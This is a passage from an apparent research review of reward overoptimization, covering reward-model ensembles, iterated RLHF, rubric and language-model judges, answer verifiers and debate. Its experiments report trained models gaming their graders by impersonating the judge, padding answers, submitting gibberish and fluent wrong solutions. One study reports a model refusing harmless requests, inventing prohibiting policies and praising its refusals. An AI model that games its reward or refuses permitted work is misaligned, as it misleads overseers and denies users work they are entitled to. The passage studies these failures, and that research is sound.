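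Suppose the five models give a bad response scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all give a better one 2.5. The bad response has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.5, but its lowest score is 1.9, so ranking by lowest score puts the better response first. Subtracting half the variance from the average does the same, since it cuts the bad response's score to about 1.0 and leaves the better one's at 2.5.

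The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which noticeably reduced the gold score. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five ensemble members.

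Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but they disagreed about optimized ones. When choosing the best of 16 responses, reward models made from different language models disagreed more than half the time. Those made from the same language model were more likely to share errors, and they overrated the responses that the others chose.

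An ensemble should therefore work better if its members come from separately trained language models. On summarization with best-of-n, such an ensemble did work better, beating the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members all came from the same language model and 85.3% for a single reward model. These gains are modest, given that they require training a language model five times.

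Even the more varied ensemble failed where all its members made the same mistake. A model trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and dropped numbers, an easy way to avoid errors, when it was trained for factual accuracy. Optimization moves responses far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble is a poor sign of uncertainty there, because every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, although it is a good sign near the boundary between good and bad responses.

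Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers and reports gold scores similar to those of three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other options, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models or adding a small set of separate parameters for each member. These methods share most of a network between members, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members with more in common will share more errors.

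### Retraining during optimization

A reward model goes wrong on responses unlike its training data, so an obvious remedy is to collect new labels on what the optimized model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. Suppose reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If distances add up and the constants stay the same, each round gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

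d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining thus adds b·d·log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at the single-round peak from 1.36 to 3.24. The formula cannot hold for very many rounds, because the gain would grow without limit as the steps got smaller. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelling new responses each round. Gold scores rose and overoptimization shrank, but most versions gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a little overoptimization. Training each reward model on the data from every round so far worked much better than using only the latest round's data or a fixed-size sample.

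Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, but it limited how far optimization could go. Continuing from the latest model often carried early damage into later rounds, and later reward models frequently failed to repair it. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round builds on the last, so their formula does not describe the more reliable procedure.

Newer work gives mixed results. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model needed only a few hundred updates before all its outputs scored highly, whatever their quality. *CoRe* proposes continually refitting the reward model to the generator's current output. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining a reward model on the exploits found so far did not prevent reward hacking in counselling and creative writing. The reward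 model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

A list of penalties for specific bad behaviours did help in that study. The system extended the list during training, and a judge applied it to every response. Training could then continue for longer and produced better responses. This method adds explicit criteria to a learned score, so its success is not evidence for learned graders on their own. The method also cannot penalize a behaviour until the model has started to show it.

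The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when the grader changes along with the model, the two may converge on a new form of reward hacking that the updated grader does not detect. New labels help only if the labeler can recognize the reward hacking.

### A gold model that is itself learned

Most of these experiments judge success with a learned "gold" model. Their main limitation is that they cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy being optimized.

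In the riddle about holes and water, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the right answer, a sponge, 0.48. By 30,000 samples, the search's gold score had recovered and passed its earlier best, but a person would say the search had lost the right answer after ten samples.

Eisenstein and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They evaluated the same optimized models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data and was prompted to pick the better response. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's evaluations revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did. Despite its size, the larger reward model was not an independent check, because it had learned from the same human choices as the proxies and could share the errors those choices encouraged.

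Ensembles may have looked so much better to Coste and colleagues partly because the same gold model labeled the training data for their proxies and scored the results. Their evaluation therefore could not reveal a fault that the gold model shared with every member of the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and checked outputs directly for length, lists and missing numbers, so they could find faults that all the reward models rewarded.

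PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are also learned graders, and they may share preferences with reward models for reasons unrelated to a particular dataset, such as similar training text. The measured curves therefore probably understate how far an optimized model departs from what people want. The relative results are more reliable. A larger reward model or more comparisons brought the proxy closer to its gold model under search, and there is no obvious reason this would not hold with careful human labels. The height of the peak and the number of nats needed to reach it could be quite different with human labels.

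## Experiments with language-model judges and rubrics

A reward model learns from one set of comparisons and is least reliable on responses unlike those in the set. A language-model judge starts with much broader knowledge, so it might recognize kinds of bad responses that no labeler compared. Several studies have tested this by training models against judges and then grading the trained models' responses by other means.

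### How a verdict becomes a reward

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues gave a judge a question, a response and a rubric written for that question. The judge marked each item as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0), and a formula turned the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

R = [Σ w·g over desirable items + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable items] / Σ |w| over all items.

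Here w is an item's weight, which is negative if the item describes something to avoid. In an invented rubric for answering a parent whose baby has a fever, saying when to seek urgent care has a weight of 5, mentioning fluids has a weight of 2, and recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children, has a weight of −3. A response that mentions fluids and doesn't recommend aspirin, but doesn't say when to seek urgent care, earns (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5.

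A judge can also grade the whole response at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked the judge for a grade from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that gives 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 produces a reward of 7.4, so training can respond to changes too small to alter the most likely grade.

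Most of these studies train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt, often eight. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how much more or less likely the response becomes. If a yes-or-no judge accepts one response in eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. A mistaken acceptance therefore has the most influence on hard prompts, where few other responses succeed.

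Subtracting the average also cancels any bias that is the same for every response in the group. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* splits a judge's score into true reward, bias and noise. In these terms, training can exploit only the part of the bias that differs between responses, such as a preference for longer ones.

### Weak and strong judges

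Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, once against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once against a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the original model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of rubric items in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were false positives.

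Every 25 training steps, they identified the items that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The high starting values partly reflect the measure, since items that a judge has only just begun to credit are often borderline, but this does not explain the increase during training.

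Training with the weak judge also caused mild overoptimization on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper reports that the model lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The weak judge's own scores did not reveal the decline, because they kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

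Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited items. In 36% of cases, the judge had accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, it had credited something that the response implied but never stated, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or a general match of topic.

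The judges' accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicted how much they would differ under training. On items that medical and scientific experts had labelled, the strong judge scored about 80 on a 100-point measure of agreement, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This gap of four to six points grew to more than 40 points in medicine by the end of training. The panel members also scored only about 80, no better than the strong judge, so some of that judge's low error rate may come from mistakes it shared with the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each configuration, so the variation between runs is unknown.

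Larger trained models did not exploit the weak judge noticeably faster. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models when they trained smaller models, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges on school mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution without the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution was right. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in 12 pairings with judges of up to 8 billion. The results for the smaller model and three judges from one family show the effect of judge size:

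| Judge's parameters | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after training (33% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate for all solutions to new problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91. Accuracy on those problems did not detectably improve in any of the 12 pairings. The accepted wrong solutions were fluent. In one, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

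The models may have failed to improve because the judges were flawed or because the models were too small to learn even from a perfect grader. Wang therefore repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of improvement. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was within the margin of error, so the judge does not explain its lack of progress in the 0.57-to-0.91 case. The falls to 25% and 9% are harder to attribute to model size, because training on correct answers left accuracy at about its starting level.

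Across the pairings, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong ones after it. Size alone predicted this less reliably. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training overcame about 37% of one judge's resistance to wrong solutions, 67% of another's and 85% of a third's. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded. Researchers have proposed debate between models as a remedy for that situation, but this pairing was not a clean test of it. The study is a single-author preprint that used very small models. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

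### Graders with the rubric and graders without it

A perfectly applied rubric can still be a poor objective. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the version trained against the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

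Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale. It rated the model lower on everything else, including factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (by 1.10) and conciseness (by 2.91). The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. People can list the facts that a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. This is the omission problem that Zhuang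 and Hadfield-Menell analysed, and using a strong judge did not remove it because the judge applied the rubric it was given.

This is weaker evidence for open concepts than it first appears, because the graders without a list judged less openly than the description suggests. They did notice faults that the list had left out, but their instructions named completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and told them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The experiment therefore compared a long list of specific items, which barely covered padding, with a short list of general ones that explicitly covered it.

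A more serious limitation is that nobody had optimized the model against the open judgement. Hundreds of training steps had pushed the model toward answers that the rubric overrated, while answers that the open judgement overrated would have appeared only by accident. Any reasonable grader left out of training has this advantage over the one used in it. If the model had trained on the open judgement instead, the rubric might have exposed the problem.

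The size of the disagreement also depends on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where about 22% of the rubric weight concerns things to avoid. Among questions where both forms of grading gave a clear majority, graders without the rubric preferred the original model on 57%, and its lead in overall quality shrank from 1.02 points to 0.24.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) extends the comparison to other subjects. Two judges from different companies compared models before and after rubric training, without seeing a rubric themselves. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Both almost always preferred the trained model in writing and usually preferred it in dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Without a rubric, the judges thus applied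 nearly opposite standards in science, so the result of training on "quality" there would depend heavily on which judge supplied the reward.

### When training optimizes the open judgement

Liu and colleagues ran the test missing from the comparison with rubrics. Their judges gave each response one overall grade, following general instructions about helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and doing exactly what the user asked. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded about 164,000 responses, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those grades. They then trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges.

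The judges that gave a grade immediately all failed in the same way reward models do. The trained models' grades from their own judge climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while their grades from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Other judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its grades, and wrote out their own reasoning before grading. Models trained against these judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, and the gold judge gave them very high grades. By the measure used in most experiments on overoptimization, the reasoning judges had withstood optimization.

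Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from one such model and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, claimed that an invented policy prohibited them, and added text praising the refusal. When asked for an essay about good habits, for example, it didn't write one. The gold judge kept rewarding these responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training, also preferred the model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public benchmark.

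These responses resemble the molecular smiley faces in Yudkowsky's argument because a person would reject them at a glance. Wang's fluent but wrong solutions differ because an inattentive person might accept them too. In both cases, judges were applying a criterion stated in ordinary words. Neither failure required a judge that is weak by the standards of ordinary tests, since the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment is the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge.

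Accuracy on ordinary responses again failed to predict how well a judge would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning first agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the gold judge's grades rose for models trained against the reasoning judge and soon fell for models trained against the other. Reasoning judges that had learned only from the gold judge's grades, without its reasoning, also failed in the same way. One likely explanation is that the successful reasoning judge copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so responses that exploited one also exploited the other. In that case, the high gold grades reflect shared errors more than robustness.

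The experiment trained only small models, and just one of the three starting models reached such high scores on the public benchmark. But the judges' much greater capability did not stop a small model from finding responses that defeated them.

### Broad and detailed criteria

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a detailed list would hold up better. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that graded immediately used these rubrics both while learning to grade and while supplying rewards. On ordinary responses, the rubrics raised the smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before training and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterward, but models trained against the smaller judge still exploited it.

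*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* held the criteria fixed and changed how the judge used them. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the usual weighted sum of rubric items. The model's coverage score, based on detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required a referral that was not buried in text.

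A weighted sum lets easy items make up for a missing important one. Edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases showed this without any training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter did not restore the physicians' score, so length was not the main cause of the collapse.

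Having the judge score the whole list at once, with the same wording, recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Grouping the items so that each group counted only if all its items were met recovered a third. The whole-list result is more informative than a comparison with graders outside the training, because here the training optimized the more open judgement. Optimizing it did less damage than optimizing the item-by-item sum, but still left answers well below the untrained model's standard. A third version grouped and rewrote the items and added conditions that could void a whole group, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, recovering about 38% of the loss, and also improved coverage. Improving the explicit criteria thus achieved about as much as using a more open judgement. Language models did all the grading in this study, even where physicians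 had written the criteria.

The most favourable evidence for a very broad criterion comes from an older study that used much larger models. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced most of a list of principles with roughly one, "do what's best for humanity". In their method, one language model writes two responses, another chooses between them by applying a principle, and a reward model learns from many such choices. For comparison, they trained a reward model on principles against five specific tendencies, such as stating a desire for power or for self-preservation.

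The reward model trained on the general principle was slightly worse at detecting those tendencies, but it was better at recognizing ordinary harmful content than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used this reward model to train a model with 175 billion parameters. Human raters found this larger model almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles about harm, and it expressed much less desire for power. Because humans rated the models, this result is more independent than most comparisons of judges. But it measures how good a model each set of principles produced, not how much further search each could withstand.

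Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), discussing their work, explains that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase such as "good for humanity" from its training data. This can favour the views best represented in that data, and designers may have trouble noticing it before deployment. So although a broad principle leaves out less than a list of specific ones, its omissions are harder to find.

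### Which errors training finds

A judge may have many flaws that a particular model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed that the first flaw to be exploited is the one that earns the most mistaken rewards at the start. With N responses per training step, that number is

N × p × f,

where p is how often the model produces a certain kind of bad response and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Suppose that N is 256. A flaw with p = 4% and f = 60% earns about six mistaken rewards per step. One with p = 0.3% and f = 90% earns fewer than one, even though the judge accepts it more readily.

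Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with 14 kinds of response that contain no real work, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never wrote them (19 in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data at different rates. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first kind of response it exploited was the one with the highest p × f, the product of production rate and false-positive rate. The kind with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six runs, and the kind produced most often in two. All 12 runs used hard problems, where GRPO gives a rare accepted response a larger advantage.

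When Lyu and colleagues blocked the previously exploited flaw in two runs, another replaced it after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps. A judge's accuracy also did not reliably indicate how well it would resist exploitation. One judge scored 97.9% on a standard test and an earlier version scored 93.3%, but on hard problems the model being trained learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the earlier version in one of three. Better judges withstood more search in the experiments by Mahmoud and by Wang, but here the judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers accepted more of the unusual ones. The study covers one small model with deliberately planted behaviours, so it is better evidence of which flaw is exploited first than of how often exploitation happens without planting.

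A judge's mistaken rejections can also affect how a model answers new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. They made the judges strict because models trained with lenient ones learned to answer everything. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model gave the right capital 94% of the time.

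To confirm the cause, the researchers started from a less strict set of verdicts and assigned only those 12 by hand. Accepting all 12 led the model to refuse 5% of such capitals, and rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%. By contrast, when a grader rewarded wrong answers at random, the model memorized them for the training questions but gave such answers to new questions no more often than chance would predict. Errors that fall into a recognizable category are thus far more damaging than the same number of scattered errors, and a learned judge's errors often fall into categories.

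Neither overall accuracy nor the refusal rate revealed the damage. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges rejected the same answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers and led the two models to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had previously answered correctly.

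## Experiments that optimize both kinds of objective on the same task

Comparing a written rule from one experiment with a learned grader from another also means comparing different tasks, models and amounts of search. A few experiments avoid most of this problem by optimizing both kinds of objective on the same task, but in each of them something besides the kind of grader also differs.

### Choosing summaries by word overlap or by reward model

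Stiennon and colleagues had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post. They then selected the highest-scoring summary separately under ROUGE and under each of three reward models. Labelers compared the selected summaries with human-written ones, so the true value was measured by human choices rather than by a learned gold model.

ROUGE's selections peaked at a much lower preference rate than those of any reward model, and after fewer samples. They then appear to have deteriorated much faster.

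The peak is low partly because ROUGE rewards similarity to the human-written summary. A copy of that summary would get the highest possible score, but labelers compared each selection with the same summary, so a copy would win only half the time. A summary can beat the human one only by differing from it, which tends to lower its ROUGE score. Reward models don't have this limit, and reinforcement learning against one produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries labelers preferred to the human ones 61% of the time.

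ROUGE also became less informative as summaries improved. On pairs of summaries from supervised models, it matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, which is chance, while the reward models still matched them 62% of the time. Good summaries often differ in ways that word overlap does not measure. For instance, single-word ROUGE gives "My boss accused my friend" and "My friend accused my boss" the same score. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed people's roles in human-written summaries, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

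This is good evidence for learned graders under light search, since best-of-2,048 amounts to about 6.6 nats. With reinforcement learning, the same researchers pushed a model to about 250 nats against an early reward model, whose scores were by then negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. They did not push a model equally far against ROUGE, so the experiment does not show which proxy would do worse under heavy optimization.

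Labelers had also already corrected some of the reward models' errors that best-of-n search finds, while ROUGE was unchanged. More than 10,000 of the comparisons used to train the final reward models included a summary that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of n, with n as high as 512. These corrections probably do not explain the whole difference, because one of the three reward models, an earlier version whose training data included selections from at most 63 samples, also beat ROUGE.

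The reward models were biased toward long summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. But a written rule protected the reward models too, because the task limited summaries to 48 tokens, which left little room to exploit this bias.

Böhm and others, whom Stiennon and colleagues cite, had earlier found the same ordering on news articles. They trained a reward model on human ratings of only 2,500 summaries, and people preferred the summarizer trained on that reward to one trained on ROUGE.

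### Checking mathematics against an answer key

A written rule can come much closer to the true objective in mathematics, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind on questions from four training datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with two people's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 responses.

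When these programs accepted an answer, it was correct about 99% of the time or more. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged only 86%. For example, a program might reject 45° if the answer key gave the angle as π/4.

The 86% figure matches the simplest of the three programs, which mainly compares strings of text. The program that Huang and colleagues later used in training recognized about 93% of correct answers on the same datasets, but only 47% on a dataset of general science questions, whose answers vary more in form.

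Such rejections do more harm as a model improves. Suppose a model answers a question correctly eight times and the program rejects one answer because it is in degrees. Under GRPO, the rejected answer gets an advantage of about −2.5 and each of the others about +0.35, so the model learns only to avoid degrees. A stronger model gets more questions right on every attempt, and those questions give no training signal, so a larger share of the signal that remains can come from the program's mistakes. The programs' recall also fell for stronger models, because these models solved harder questions whose answers the programs handled badly.

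Huang and colleagues tried to recover the rejected answers with a hybrid verifier. The program checks each answer first, and a language model, which also has the answer key, judges only the answers that the program rejects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this hybrid and with the program alone. Adding a general-purpose language model that had not been specially trained to verify answers raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer, but training longer with the program alone did not close the gap.

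Two other verifiers, both fine-tuned to check answers, gave very different results. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Other researchers had built general-verifier, and Huang and colleagues built R1-Distill-Verifier. The figures show test accuracy in percent at the best point of each training run.

| Training questions | Program alone | Program plus general-verifier | Program plus R1-Distill-Verifier |
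|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Fine-tuning made R1-Distill-Verifier more accurate on ordinary responses. On answers that the program rejected, it raised recall from 49% to 62% and precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 68% to 73%. Yet the model trained on the verifier's rewards learned to exploit it on all three datasets. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply while the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments fell steeply. The model was answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The table understates the damage because it gives each run's best result, which can't be identified without a separate measure of accuracy.

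An accurate program did not prevent this because the hybrid accepts an answer if either the program or the language model accepts it. This reduces false negatives, but any answer the language model wrongly accepts earns a reward, even if the program correctly rejects it, as it does with an opening brace. Requiring both to accept would block this exploit, but it would bring back the rejection of 45°.

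Huang and colleagues also trained against xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Accuracy on a set of 2024 competition problems rose to 21.7% and did not collapse late in training, while the run with the untrained verifier peaked at 20.4%. The researchers suggest that an answer can influence the verdict in more ways when the verifier writes out its reasoning, for example by opening with a confident claim that it is correct.

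That explanation conflicts with the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which judges that graded immediately failed and reasoning judges appeared to hold up longer. The results may differ because xVerify only had to compare an answer with a key, which may require little reasoning, while Liu and colleagues' judges graded open-ended writing. The version of xVerify used in training was also twice the size of R1-Distill-Verifier, and general-verifier did well even though it reasons in writing. One successful run is too little evidence to attribute the success to the form of the verdict.

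The untrained verifier may have withstood optimization partly by luck. In separate tests it accepted meaningless symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time, but the model being trained did not learn to exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model was too weak to find the flaw. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw matters only if the model sometimes produces the response that exploits it.

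### Judging mathematics without the answer

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In one version, the written objective was a program that gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Developers call this a verifiable reward. In the other version, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution without the key and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.

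Accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3% with the verifiable reward. With the judge, it peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was grading a model more capable than itself.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

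MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20, although the share of solutions it accepts rises from 75% to 96%. Against the judge alone, MCC declined steadily during training.

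The trained model exploited the judge by writing as if it were the judge, or a critic who had already reviewed the work. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The written rule clearly did better here, but the experiment could not reveal its weaknesses because Kenton and colleagues measured true value the same way the verifiable reward did, by matching final answers to the key. Both the measure and the reward count a right answer reached by bad reasoning as a success. The experiment therefore tested the written rule against itself. Errors that a reward model shares with the gold model go undetected for the same reason.

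### What the gap between training and validation reward measures

One result from this experiment seems to favour the judge. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller with the judge than with the verifiable reward.

Because the same grader scores both sets, this gap measures how well the model's learning carries over to new problems, not how accurate the grader is. Suppose a model trained with an answer key gets 95% of training problems right and 77% of new ones, a gap of 18 points. A second model gets an average reward of 0.95 from a judge on training problems and 0.94 on new ones, but solves only 65% of the new ones. Its gap is 1 point, although the judge overrates it by 29 points.

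Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the problems. The gap widened a lot with the verifiable reward but only a little with the judge. They conclude that learning to convince the judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics. A method for solving one geometry problem may help with few others, but a sentence that impersonates the judge can work on any problem.

The smaller gap is therefore a warning sign rather than evidence of robustness. Developers often test a trained model on new problems to see whether it has memorized the old ones, but this test can miss the exploitation entirely if the same judge grades the answers. Kenton and colleagues add that a model could learn an exploit from even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

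### Debate as a remedy

To remedy this, they trained the model to play two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution, and as the critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before voting. The solver's reward is the share of votes that favour the solution, and the critic gets the rest, so if six of eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Critiques should help the judge because real errors should be easier to attack than correct steps. Suppose the judge alone would accept a right solution 90% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 95% of the time, so that training favours the wrong one. If a critique points out the error and lowers acceptance of the wrong solution to 40%, while weaker objections lower acceptance of the right one only to 80%, training favours the right one.

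With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the verifiable reward. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Slower learning may explain part of debate's stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A lower learning rate could delay reward hacking with or without a critic, though it explains the higher peak less easily. The stated 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is also too high, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

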